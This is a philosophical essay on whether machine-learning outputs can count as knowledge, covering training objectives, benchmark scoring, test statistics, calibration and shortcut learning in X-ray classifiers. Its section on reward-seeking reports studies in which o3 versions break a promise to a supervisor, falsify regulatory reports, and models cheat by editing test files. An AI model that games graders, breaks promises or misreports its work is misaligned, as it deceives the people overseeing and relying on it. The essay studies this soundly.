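In pre-training, the loss for each token is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Suppose that in some context 70% of documents name Canberra as Australia's capital and 30% name Sydney. The model minimises its average loss by giving Sydney a probability of 0.3, and if every document had said Sydney, it would have done best by always predicting Sydney. Pre-training therefore strengthens whatever fits the text, and truth matters only because people often know what they are writing about. The worked examples in the next stage are better material, but the model still learns to match them whether or not they are true.

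Writers have often checked what they say against records, instruments and other people, and the effects of those checks can survive in a model trained on their words. Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, calls this inherited connection to the facts *derivative answerability*. After training, new facts can't affect the output unless someone adds a live source, such as a search tool. Reynolds compares two sources for the claim that a sample contains 3.2 mg of lead. A calibrated test might produce it, with logs and standards that would expose an error. A text-only model might produce the same sentence because figures like that are common in reports of such tests. If the sample does contain 3.2 mg, the model's sentence is true, but its truth owes little to how the model produced it.

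Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) show in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that pre-training leads to some false outputs even if everything in the training text is true. They prove that a model's rate of false outputs is, roughly, at least twice the rate at which it would misclassify statements as valid or invalid in a corresponding test. Some facts, such as the birthdays of obscure people, follow no pattern that would help a model pass such a test. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, we should expect a model fresh from pre-training to get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. Its wrong answers will still be plausible dates, because it has learned what a birthday looks like.

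To train on human preferences, developers commonly ask people which of two answers is better and then train a second network, called a reward model, to predict their choices. If $r(A)$ and $r(B)$ are its scores for the two answers, the usual formula is

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A)-r(B))}}.$$

The developers then train the language model to produce answers with high scores. Nothing in the formula refers to truth. When raters can easily spot a mistake, truth helps to explain which answers training favors, but when they can't, a false answer that reads well can score as high as a true one. Reynolds therefore expects this kind of feedback to improve a model's conversational fit before it improves the connection between its outputs and the facts. An automated rater can also miss certain kinds of mistakes, so using one instead of people doesn't remove the difficulty.

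The case that training made truth the system's function is strongest when a program checks answers against a known solution, as it can for many mathematics problems. If the answer key is right, training keeps a way of doing algebra because it leads to correct answers. In programming, the check is often a set of tests, and code can pass all of them without working properly.

A benchmark can reward guessing even if its answer key is perfect. Kalai and colleagues point out that most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Nearly all of the ten influential benchmarks they reviewed gave no credit for "I don't know". Under this scoring, a model with a 30% chance of being right earns 0.3 points on average by guessing and none by admitting ignorance. Developers use benchmark scores to compare models, so a version that guesses has an advantage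 over an otherwise identical version that admits uncertainty.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold $t$ in the question and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. If the chance of being right is $p$, the expected score for answering is then

$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t},$$

which is positive only when $p$ is greater than $t$. With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer costs three points, so a guess with a 30% chance of success has an expected score of 0.3 − 2.1 = −1.8.

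Guessing is an awkward case for the idea that truth must explain what survived, because it meets that condition. Only the correct guesses earned points, so guessing could have the function of producing true answers, much as sperm have the function of fertilising eggs although very few do. The separate requirement of reliability, which both Plantinga and Graham include, rules out warrant for these guesses.

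### Correct answers or the grader's approval

A system that scores well might have learned to give correct answers or to work out what the scoring program, or grader, will accept. Both produce the same outputs as long as the grader rewards only correct answers. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tell them apart by measuring *reward-seeking*, the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. They measure it by changing those beliefs.

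The researchers make two copies of a model and train each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. One copy's documents imply, for instance, that the grader prefers double quotation marks in code while the company's leadership prefers single ones. The other copy's documents imply the reverse. If $f$ is a feature of the code, $G$ the grader and $D$ the other authority, the measure is

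$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate}_f(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - \text{rate}_f(G_{\neg f}, D_f).$$

The first term is how often the code has feature $f$ when the documents say that the grader wants it and the other authority doesn't. The second is how often the code has it when the documents say that the other authority wants it and the grader doesn't. A positive gap means that the model tends to follow the grader. The documents need this conflict because a model that learned only about the grader's preference might infer that users share it, and follow it to help them.

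Højmark and colleagues applied this method to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in a reinforcement-learning run without safety training. Later versions sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. The gap changed comparatively little when the conflict was between two of those other authorities.

The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), also reports a test that is closer to truthfulness. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could complete its task only by using that tool. The documents said either that the grader rewarded task completion and the leadership wanted honesty, or the reverse. The table gives the share of trials in which the model broke its promise.

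| Version of o3 | Grader said to reward task completion | Grader said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

A second test, in which the model was under pressure to falsify regulatory reports, showed a similar pattern. Some evidence also suggests that the method measures what it is supposed to. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had separately trained two models that learned to cheat on programming tasks by editing the test files. On a question of coding style, the average grader gap was 86 percentage points in one of them, compared with 33 in the original model, and 15 in the other, up from 2.

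The o3 results come from one training run, mostly on short programming tasks, and the increase was smaller and less certain on some tests than on others. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) applied the method to Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, and did not find the effect. Training on checked answers may therefore produce reward-seeking in only some systems.

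*Physics of RL* hypothesizes that more varied reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely. In its toy mathematical model, enough variety can make reward-seeking dominant even if it starts out very unlikely. This makes sense because a trick for solving equations helps only with equations, while working out what a grader will reward can help with equations, programs and essays. Lambert estimates that current reinforcement learning uses about a million environments. The toy model doesn't show that variety has this effect in real systems, but researchers may be able to test such arguments. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, presents a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common.

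### Does it matter why the answers are true?

Plantinga holds that a belief has warrant only if the relevant part of the design plan aims at truth. A model that gives true answers only because it has learned to give whatever earns a reward seems to fail this condition. If its developers intended it to aim at truth, it isn't working as they intended, so its outputs would still lack warrant by his standard.

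It is less clear how Graham's standard applies here, because it only requires forming true beliefs to be *a* function of the process. The tendency to follow the grader survived training partly because it produced correct answers when graders rewarded them, but it survived for other reasons when graders rewarded agreeable answers or code that passed the tests. The more varied the rewards were, the less truth can explain why the tendency survived.

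The verdict also depends on what we count as the model's belief. A model that falsifies a report may have an accurate internal record of the figures it is changing. The process that formed the record could have truth as its function even if the process that chose the words did not. The model's belief might then be warranted, but that would not help someone who read the report.

A reliabilist would reply that truth needn't be the aim. Witnesses who tell the truth only because they fear a perjury charge can still give a jury knowledge, as long as that fear reliably keeps them truthful. Similarly, a model that seeks reward can be a reliable source if the answers that earn reward are nearly always true.

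This is a good reply for the user's belief, but the reliabilist still has to count the situations in which people actually use the model, when usually nobody is grading it. Safety could fail as well. The late version of o3 broke its promise in 9% of trials with one set of documents and in 87% with the other, so its honesty in the first condition depended heavily on what it had learned about the grader. If it could easily have learned something else, its honest answers could easily have been dishonest. A reliabilist can therefore use what training selected for as evidence about where reliability is likely to fail.

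### Two identical networks

We can compare the standards using Swampman's counterpart, the network whose randomly generated weights happen to match those of a trained mole classifier. Nobody intended this chance network to diagnose anything. Suppose someone runs the same photograph through both networks, both return "melanoma", and the patient has melanoma.

The table assumes that the trained network is reliable at this clinic and that standards written for beliefs can apply to a classifier's outputs.

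| Standard | Trained network | Chance network |
|---|---|---|
| Goldman's reliable processes | Passes | Passes if the process is "using a network with these weights", but fails if it is "using a network with random weights" |
| Safety | Passes, if nearby cases are also easy to classify | The same, if we hold the weights fixed |
| Plantinga's design plan | Passes, if the makers' plan counts | Fails, because there is no way it is supposed to work |
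| Simion and Kelp's functional norms | Has both kinds of function, if diagnostic systems already have a history of success | Has neither kind to begin with |
| Graham's definition, with etiological functions | Passes | Fails until it has a suitable history |
| Graham's definition, with organisational functions | Fails if only living systems can have functions | Fails for the same reason |

Ordinary copying makes the etiological verdict look a little strange. The clinic's computer holds a copy of the trained network, and that file was never itself trained. It presumably inherits its function, as a newborn's heart does, because it is a copy of something that worked. The chance network's file contains exactly the same numbers but isn't a copy of anything, so no one could tell by examining the two files which one produces warranted outputs.

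The difference may not last long either. Suppose engineers test the chance network on 1,000 new photographs and install it at the clinic because it is right about 950 of them. Its accuracy now explains why it is there, so it has at least the beginnings of an etiological function. Before the test, anyone who knew that the weights were random had a powerful defeater for the network's outputs. Now the dermatologist has much the same reason to rely on either network.

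Boyce and Moon might still say that the chance network is right by accident, as they say of the clock whose hands Gloria's sister spun at random. But nobody had checked that clock. If her sister had compared it with the radio and left the hands alone because they were right, it would be much harder to deny that Gloria could learn the time from it.

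## Measuring reliability inside the environment

Once the process and the environment are written down, an assessor can measure reliability by sampling. For the mole classifier, this means freezing the software, picking patients at random from the clinics in question, running their photographs through the program and comparing each output with a biopsy result. The share of correct outputs in the sample estimates the share across the whole environment.

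### What a held-out test guarantees

Let $R$ be the classifier's error rate over the whole environment and $\hat R$ its error rate on $n$ test cases. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, limits how often the two can be far apart:

$$P(|\hat R - R| \geq \varepsilon) \leq 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

If we set the right-hand side to a small number $\delta$ and solve for the margin $\varepsilon$, we get

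$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

For 95% confidence, $\delta$ is 0.05. With 10,000 test cases the margin is $\sqrt{3.69/20{,}000}$, or about 1.4 percentage points. If the classifier labels 95% of the test photographs correctly, we can be fairly confident that it would label between 93.6% and 96.4% of the photographs in the environment correctly. Strictly, the 95% confidence describes the method: at least 95 in 100 tests of this size would give a figure within the margin of the true accuracy. With 1,000 photographs the margin grows to 4.3 points, and with 100 it is 13.6. An assessor who is only worried that the classifier is less accurate than its test result can use the one-sided version in *When Is Accuracy Evidence?* (Gorriz, 2026), which replaces $2/\delta$ with $1/\delta$ and reduces the margin for 10,000 cases to 1.2 points.

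The proof in *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) assumes that the classifier is fixed and that the test cases are separate from the training data and drawn independently from the distribution on which we want to know the classifier's error rate. Ten photographs of the same mole therefore don't count as ten cases. If the classifier is used on cases from another distribution, the proof's guarantee doesn't apply to them. The proof doesn't depend on how the classifier works, so a classifier that responds to rulers in the photographs gets the same guarantee as one that responds to moles.

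Hoeffding's inequality requires far more samples than necessary when errors are rare. *Understanding Understanding* (2024) uses the example of showing that a chatbot gives ridiculous answers less than 0.052% of the time. Even if no ridiculous answers turned up, an assessor using Hoeffding's inequality would need about 5.5 million questions. With the Chernoff bound, which is much tighter for rates near zero, the assessor would need fewer than 10,000.

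If a hospital has too few biopsies for a separate test set, its engineers can use cross-validation. They split the data into, say, ten parts, train ten classifiers that each leave out one part, test each classifier on the part it left out, and average the results. Gorriz warns against treating this as ten independent experiments, because the training sets overlap. In a small and varied sample, some of the training sets may also contain no examples of a rare kind of melanoma. None of the ten classifiers is the one the dermatologist will use, so in terms of the generality problem, cross-validation measures the reliability of a way of building classifiers rather than of that particular classifier.

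### Leaked questions and reused tests

The guarantee fails if the test cases were also in the training data. Suppose a language model would answer 60% of new questions correctly, but 30% of the test questions have leaked and it has memorised all of their answers. Its expected score is

$$0.7 \times 60\% + 0.3 \times 100\% = 72\%.$$

A bigger test doesn't help if the same share of it has leaked. The margin shrinks, but it shrinks around 72%.

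Such leaks do happen. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Mingqi Wu and colleagues (2025) gave language models the first 60% of each question in MATH-500, a popular set of mathematics problems, and had them continue the text. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model from Alibaba, reproduced the rest of the question exactly in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. On questions that appeared after the Qwen model's release, its rate fell to zero. These results are very hard to explain unless many of the MATH-500 questions were in the Qwen model's training data, though they don't show how many points the leak added to its score.

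A subtler leak occurs when builders use the same test repeatedly. If they try 1,000 finished classifiers on the same 10,000 cases and keep the best, a margin that covers all 1,000 at once is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2 \times 1{,}000/0.05)}{20{,}000}} \approx 0.023,$$

or 2.3 points instead of 1.4. That is a small price, but the calculation assumes that the builders settled on all 1,000 classifiers beforehand. If they look at each result before designing the next classifier, the later designs depend on the test cases and the calculation no longer applies. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, lists a related complaint from critics of benchmarks, that researchers may come to build models that exploit quirks of the test data.

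The best remedy is to use cases the builders have never had access to. This is fairly easy for the mole classifier, because the clinics will have new patients next month. For a language model trained on much of the public web, somebody has to write new questions and keep them private.

### Which outputs to count

A single accuracy figure can mislead even if the test was fair. Suppose 200 of 10,000 patients have melanoma. The classifier catches 180 of them and correctly clears 95% of the patients without it.

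| Output | Patient has melanoma | Mole is harmless | Share of these outputs that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Melanoma" | 180 | 490 | 26.9% |
| "Benign" | 20 | 9,310 | 99.8% |

Overall, the classifier is correct for 94.9% of patients, while a program that always answered "benign" would be correct for 98%. But the dermatologist relies only on the output on the screen. By Goldman's rule for inference, the justification for a melanoma diagnosis depends on how often "melanoma" outputs are correct, and nearly three quarters of them are wrong. A dermatologist is therefore probably justified in believing every "benign" output, but not every "melanoma" output.

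Dividing up the results also makes the margins wider. The test contains only 670 "melanoma" outputs, so the margin for their accuracy is 5.2 points. The share of melanomas that the classifier catches is measured on 200 patients, so its margin is 9.6 points. Accuracy for each group of patients, which mattered so much for the programs that labelled faces, also has a wider margin, and a small group may need its own test.

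If the dermatologist can overrule the classifier, the assessor should also count the final diagnoses, because a competent doctor using a reliable classifier can be less reliable than the classifier alone. *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, Facchini and Durán, 2026) cites a meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than 100 studies. People with AI assistance often did better than people without it, but on prediction tasks they did worse on average than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI.

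### Confidence and calibration

Many systems also attach a confidence to each answer. A system is *calibrated* if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p$$

for every level $p$. To measure this, assessors usually group the outputs by confidence and average the gaps between confidence and accuracy, weighting each group by its size. The result is the *expected calibration error*. For example, suppose a classifier is right in 540 of 600 outputs with 90% confidence, and in 360 of 400 outputs with 99% confidence. The first group has no gap and the second has a gap of nine points, so the error is 0.4 × 9 = 3.6 points.

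Calibration helps with the generality problem. The user can see the classifier's confidence before anyone knows the right answer, so "believing this classifier when its confidence is at least 99%" is a narrower process that nobody chose by checking where the classifier succeeds. But a calibrated system can still be useless. If 2% of a clinic's patients have melanoma, a program that gives every patient a 2% chance is perfectly calibrated there but can't tell one mole from another. The same program would be miscalibrated at a clinic where 10% have melanoma.

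Language models tend to be fairly well calibrated after pre-training and less so after later training. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives an expected calibration error of 0.7 percentage points before the later training and 7.4 after it, measured on a set of multiple-choice questions. Kalai and colleagues attribute the first figure to the pre-training loss, which a model can lower by correcting probabilities that are systematically too high or too low. Later training has other aims, and most benchmarks reward guessing.

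Training in reasoning doesn't seem to fix this. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko et al., 2025) tested 20 models on whether they declined to answer questions that were unanswerable or too vague. Training in reasoning made models worse at this, by 24% on average, and larger models were not much better than smaller ones. Companies have released many stronger models since, so these figures don't estimate the current version's calibration, but they are a reason to measure it.

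### How reliable is reliable enough?

Goldman and Plantinga both decline to set a threshold, so an assessor has to choose one. The lower end of the margin of error should meet that threshold. For example, a classifier tested on 1,000 cases would need to score about 93.9% for its one-sided lower bound to reach a threshold of 90%.

The philosopher Paul Humphreys thinks that no threshold for the frequency of errors is enough to establish that a system is a source of knowledge, because a single terrible error can show that it isn't. *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán 2025) illustrates this with the Ariane 5 rocket. Its guidance software had worked on Ariane 4, but on the new rocket a velocity value was too large for the software's number format, and the rocket destroyed itself about 37 seconds after launch. Nobody would go on trusting the software after that failure,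 even though one failure hardly changes its record.

Durán replies that some such errors are bad luck. He suggests running the algorithm again under similar conditions. If the error recurs, it is almost certainly systematic, and we should find out what was wrong with our grounds for trusting the algorithm. Otherwise we can continue to trust it. This works for temporary hardware faults but not very well for trained classifiers. A network with fixed weights normally gives the same answer to the same photograph, so nearly all of its mistakes would count as systematic, including those within the expected 5% error rate. It would be more useful to try similar photographs and see how far the error spreads.

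A reliabilist could also say that a terrible error matters because it is evidence of other failures. The Ariane failure revealed a whole range of velocities at which the software would always fail. If an error doesn't reveal a wider pattern of failure, its seriousness seems to affect whether to use the system, and perhaps how high to set the threshold, but it doesn't make the system's other outputs any less likely to be true.

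### Indicators of reliability

Durán's reply is part of a broader theory, *computational reliabilism*. In the version that Ferrario and colleagues give, someone is justified in accepting a computational process's output as adequate for a task if and only if the process is reliable for that task. The person doesn't need to understand the algorithm's inner workings. To show that it is reliable, Durán appeals to *reliability indicators*, which *Beyond transparency* divides into three types:

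- Technical performance, such as validation against clinical data, low error rates, and a history of success with similar methods.
- Scientific practice, such as the expertise of the people involved and how well they built established concepts and theories into the system.
- Social scrutiny, such as replication, debate and further experiments by other researchers.

His favourable example is BenevolentAI's system, which searched biomedical data and proposed baricitinib, an arthritis drug, as a treatment for COVID-19. The system drew on established knowledge about genes, diseases and drugs. Other scientists then warned that the drug could harm patients with weak immune systems, and its proponents accepted limits on when to rely on the proposal.

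The unfavourable example is a network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang built in 2016 to sort people into "criminal" and "non-criminal" by their faces. They used more than 1,850 identity photographs, about 1,120 of them of people without convictions. The network scored 0.954 on a measure called AUC. When they retrained it with random labels its accuracy fell to 48%, so it had apparently found some real difference between the two sets of photographs. Durán still denies that its outputs are justified, because the network had no connection to any theory or evidence about crime. (He reads the 0.954 as the share of faces that the network classified correctly. In fact, AUC is the chance that it gives a random "criminal" face a higher score than a random "non-criminal" one.)

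Durán's verdict is surely right, but a reliabilist may not be able to reach it by his route. If reliability means that most outputs are true, the indicators are only evidence of it, and a good result on new photographs would be strong evidence whether or not the builders knew any criminology. The problem is that the test's labels recorded whether a person was wanted or convicted, which isn't the same as being a criminal, and the two sets of photographs could have differed in ways unrelated to crime. A network can be very reliable at telling which set a photograph came from and still be no guide to whether the person is a criminal, which is what people take its output to show. Durán's second type of indicator is useful because experts in a subject are most likely to notice such problems.

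He leaves some practical questions open, including how much weight each indicator deserves and what to do when they conflict. He agrees with Goldman about the dermatologist who just believes the screen, though only the colleague who studied the test results can show that the classifier is reliable.

### Believing an output and acting on it

In *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough*, Smart, James and colleagues (2020) grant that reliability can justify believing a model's output. They think most people who use machine learning are already reliabilists without realising it, since they trust models that nobody can explain. But they deny that reliability can morally justify using a model to make serious decisions about people. One of their examples is COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely prisoners are to reoffend. A prisoner who gets a high score can't tell the program about extenuating circumstances.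 Smart and colleagues argue that people need to be able to contest such decisions and hold someone accountable for them, so institutions should build a "moral wrapper" of human procedures around the model.

This isn't an objection to a reliabilist theory of warrant, because the theory is about belief rather than action. A parole board might know that 60% of the people in a prisoner's group reoffend and still be wrong to refuse release on that basis alone. It can also be right to act on an output that nobody should believe. Only 27% of the "melanoma" outputs in the table above are correct, but a 27% chance of melanoma is a good reason for a biopsy.

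Smart and colleagues go too far when they say that reliabilism leaves no room for challenges to an output. On Goldman's theory, people who ignore good evidence against a belief aren't justified in holding it, and a right to contest a decision is one way to let someone present such evidence. Durán describes how NarxCare, a program that looks for drug misuse, wrongly flagged a patient called Kathryn because her pets' prescriptions were listed under her name. A doctor who heard this from Kathryn would have a defeater for the program's output. If the clinic gave her no chance to explain, the doctor might never find out. Still, Smart and colleagues would presumably want her to have that chance even if the program were right about her, and no reliability figure could show that she isn't owed it.

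### Checking a gauge against itself

On reliabilist views, people can be justified in believing an output before anyone has shown that its source is reliable. Titelbaum's *Tell Me You Love Me* sets out an objection to these views that Jonathan Vogel based on this consequence. Roxanne's fuel gauge is reliable, but she has no evidence about it either way. One day she sees that it reads "F" and believes that the tank is full. From these two beliefs she concludes that the gauge was right on this occasion. She does the same every day for months, notes that the gauge has been right every time, and infers that it is reliable.

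Every step seems to follow Goldman's rules. Roxanne's eyesight and the gauge are reliable, the deductions are valid, and the final inference is ordinary induction from true premises. His proviso about ignored evidence doesn't help, because she isn't ignoring any. But she can't establish that the gauge is reliable just by looking at it. Philosophers call this *bootstrapping*. A dermatologist could do the same with 1,000 outputs from the classifier, counting each one as correct because the classifier produced it. The classifier would score 100%, and a careless application of Hoeffding's inequality would then seem to show that its true accuracy was at least 95.7%.

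Titelbaum thinks the problem with bootstrapping is that it is a "no-lose investigation". Roxanne knows in advance that her project can't give her evidence against the gauge, but that if the gauge is reliable she will end up justified in believing so. He compares her to a king who wonders whether his jester is a ladies' man and orders him to tell stories of his conquests, true ones if he is and convincing inventions if he isn't. Even if all the stories are true, the king learns nothing about the jester from them.

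It is hard to block the reasoning without causing other problems. Vogel proposed that nobody can use a rule for forming beliefs to justify the belief that the same rule is reliable. Cohen (2010), in *Bootstrapping, Defeasible Reasoning, and A Priori Justification*, tests this on someone who checks their colour vision by looking at coloured cards and assuming that each card is the colour it appears to be. Suppose an oracle has told them that if their colour vision ever works some number of times in a row, it is reliable. Once they believe it has worked that many times, they can deduce that it is reliable. If Vogel's ban covers deduction, they can be justified in believing both premises but not what the premises entail. If it covers only induction, it does not block the absurd argument. Douven and Kelp (2013), in *Proper bootstrapping*, are more optimistic and argue that fairly modest restrictions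 on the reasoning are enough to save reliabilism.

Another option is to require people to have some justification for trusting a source before they believe anything based on it. Cohen points out that this may make knowledge impossible, since it is hard to see how anyone could learn that perception is reliable without using perception. The requirement is less worrying for a classifier, because people can check its reliability by other means.

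Checking a system's outputs against each other is only a little better than what Roxanne does. If a language model names two different capitals for Germany, at least one answer is wrong, so a model can at least fail this test. But Cohen observes that someone to whom red things always looked green would never run into a contradiction. A model that has learned a mistake thoroughly could repeat it in every answer and mark it correct whenever it graded its own work.

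Biopsies are an improvement because a biopsy can come back "benign" when the screen indicates melanoma. They don't fully solve the problem, since someone still needs grounds for trusting the biopsies. A reliabilist can reply that the biopsies only need to be reliable, even if no one has shown that they are. Roxanne also relied on being allowed to trust a reliable source without first showing that it was reliable, but she had no test that her gauge could fail.

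The labels also limit what the test can establish. If up to 3% of them are wrong, the classifier's true accuracy can be up to three points below its measured accuracy, on top of the sampling margin. A classifier that agrees with 98% of 10,000 labels may be right only 93.6% of the time, and a larger test would reduce the sampling margin of 1.4 points but not the three points from labelling errors. The worst case is more likely if the same laboratory labelled both the training and the test photographs. Suppose its pathologists always mistake a certain kind of harmless mole for a melanoma. The classifier learns the mistake from the training labels, and its wrong answers then match the test labels. Titelbaum complains that philosophers have said very little about what makes a check independent. At a minimum, the check shouldn't share its errors with the thing it is checking. A second laboratory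 might not be independent enough if its pathologists learned from the same textbooks, but following the patients for several years could expose some mistakes that both laboratories make.

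## Checking whether correct outputs are right by luck

Following patients for several years would give a more accurate count of the mole classifier's mistakes, but it wouldn't show whether the classifier had been responding to moles or to rulers, because the count doesn't depend on how the classifier reaches its answers.

A ruler in the photograph is an example of a *shortcut*, a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but isn't what the task is about. Suppose that rulers appear in 98% of a hospital's photographs of melanomas and 2% of its photographs of harmless moles. A network that only detects rulers will label 98% of the photographs correctly. The edges and colours of moles are harder to learn and might give only 90% accuracy. Once the network detects rulers, its loss is low, so further training does little to make it learn about moles. It will also score about 98%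 on held-out photographs from the same hospital.

Chest X-rays contain real cues of this kind. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung, or pneumothorax, with a tube called a chest drain. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) describes the drain as a typical shortcut for classifiers meant to detect collapsed lungs. A classifier that relies on the drain would do well on patients already diagnosed and treated, but could miss those who most need a diagnosis. According to *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026), starting from a modern pre-trained image model doesn't solve the problem.

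### The Covid-19 X-ray classifiers

Early in the pandemic, researchers reported neural networks that detected Covid-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee trained networks in the same way to find out what the networks learned.

X-rays of Covid patients were scarce, so developers had combined images from separate collections, and DeGrave and colleagues did the same. Their 408 positive images came from an online repository of images gathered from scientific papers and websites, while their 112,120 negative images all came from one American hospital. Any systematic difference between the two sources therefore predicted Covid-19 perfectly. In an interview with the University of Washington's Allen School (2021), Janizek called this "worst-case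 confounding" and said it lets a system learn to recognise datasets instead of disease.

DeGrave and colleagues also built a second dataset from hospitals in one Spanish region, expecting it to contain fewer shortcuts, and trained other networks on it. For both sets of networks, the AUC, a measure of how well they ranked positive images above negative ones, was above 0.99 on held-out images from the dataset they were trained on. It was between 0.70 and 0.76 on the other dataset. Guessing would score 0.5, so the networks lost roughly half of their advantage over guessing when tested on the other dataset.

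Simpler networks did no better at the new hospitals. The drop in performance also remained when the researchers counted Spanish X-rays as positive only if a radiologist had noted evidence of Covid-19. They were testing whether the drop occurred because X-rays from scientific papers showed clearer signs of disease, whereas many Spanish patients had tested positive without showing any.

To find the shortcuts, they first used saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influence the output. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also the image edges and the small markers that label the left or right side of the body. The researchers then trained generative networks to make negative X-rays look positive and vice versa. These networks altered the lungs, but also the markers and the image edges. The classifiers reliably gave the altered images the opposite diagnosis.

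Finally, the researchers edited images by hand. When they swapped the markers between a positive and a negative image, the classifier's odds that the negative patient had Covid-19 rose from about one in a million to roughly even. Only about 4 of 1,000 swaps of random patches had a larger effect. The odds for the positive patient fell from about 22,000 to 1 to about 80 to 1, so the classifier would still have given the right diagnosis. These figures come from a single pair of images, but they show that the marker could have a large effect and that the classifier was also using other features.

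Even the scores at new hospitals may have been inflated. Some differences in how patients were positioned appeared in both datasets, and networks could still recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at hospitals they hadn't trained on. A classifier could exploit either if it was correlated with Covid-19 in both datasets. DeGrave and colleagues concluded that only a minority of their networks' performance came from genuine signs of disease.

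DeGrave thought that clinical use of such systems was rare or nonexistent. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* later confirmed that differences in sharpness and contrast predicted the diagnosis in COVIDx, an early open dataset assembled by computer scientists. Three datasets curated by medical professionals didn't have those two shortcuts, though they could have had others.

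### What is lucky about a shortcut that works?

In the original set of X-rays, the markers were an excellent guide to who had Covid-19. Training strengthened the model's response to them because that response led to correct labels. So it is not obvious why a correct output should count as lucky.

Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, uses the X-ray case to argue that reliability isn't enough for trust, because users must also be in a position to know that an output is correct. He compares the case with a Gettier case such as the stopped clock. The bad luck there is in the surroundings, whereas the X-ray classifier's dependence on luck is part of how it forms its answers. That makes it more like belief based on bare statistics. If the Blue Bus company runs 80% of a city's buses, a court that always blamed it for bus crashes would usually be right, but it wouldn't know who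 had caused any particular crash.

A simple reliabilist can deny that luck is involved. If the environment is the original collection, the process is reliable and its correct outputs have warrant. If the environment includes other hospitals, the process may be too unreliable for any of its outputs to have warrant. A drawback of this answer is that it implies a network can give warranted diagnoses by recognising where a file came from.

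Whether a correct output meets a safety condition depends on what could easily have been different. Suppose a classifier correctly reports that a patient has Covid-19. The patient might easily not have been infected, and the hospital would have put the same marker on the X-ray. The classifier might then have given the same answer, wrongly, so its actual answer was unsafe. But a repository that collected only positive cases would not have included an X-ray of an uninfected patient. If we count only images that could have entered the repository, the answer may be safe.

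The phrase "training environment" can therefore mean either the files or the hospitals that produced them. The hospitals seem the better choice, because doctors use classifiers to learn about patients, not files.

Safety doesn't rule out every shortcut, however. Vandenburgh mentions models that tell gulls from warblers by the presence of water. Such a model's correct answer about a gull is unsafe if a warbler could easily have been there instead. On an island where warblers never go near the water, the same answer would be safe, much as Fortuna's yellow-barn rule works in her district. The answer would still depend on the water, so anyone who thinks that knowledge requires the right reasons needs a further condition besides safety.

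Plantinga could argue that if the makers meant the model to recognise birds by their features, its response to water is outside the design plan, as the squawk of his refrigerator is. The model's answer about the gull would then lack warrant even on the island. For the same reason, he could deny warrant to an X-ray diagnosis that depended on markers, however rarely the markers led to a wrong one.

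On Graham's account, the training history gives no reason to say that the response to markers has the function of detecting disease rather than the source of an image. In the original collection, having Covid-19 and coming from the repository went together perfectly, so training would have strengthened exactly the same responses if the task had been to identify each image's source. Either function is compatible with the facts that make the account at first seem more lenient than safety, which are that the response survived training because it produced correct labels and that it is reliable in conditions like those of the training. If each source had supplied both positive and negative images, training could have favoured one function over the other.

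By all of these standards, dependence on a fragile cue is a problem outside the original collection. The standards differ on a shortcut that could not easily fail. A reliabilist or a defender of safety can accept its correct outputs, but Plantinga can't if the makers intended something else. An assessor therefore needs to find out both whether the classifier uses a shortcut and how easily that shortcut could fail.

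### Vary the case slightly

The easiest test is to repeat a question, or change a detail that shouldn't make it harder, and see whether the system still answers correctly. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) does this with 544 short questions, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions are grouped into 136 families, each with an original and three close variants. The correct answer can differ within a family, but the reasoning is the same.

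They put every question to 18 models six times. Their strictest measure is the probability that a model would be right on all 16 of a random selection of four tries at each question in a family. If $c_j$ is the number of correct answers to question $j$ out of six, the score for a family is

$$\prod_{j=1}^{4} \frac{\binom{c_j}{4}}{\binom{6}{4}}.$$

Suppose a model gives 23 correct answers out of 24. For the question with the one wrong answer, only 5 of the 15 ways to choose four tries leave that answer out, so the model's score for the family is 33%.

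| Model | Correct on a single try | Correct on all 16 tries in a family |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |

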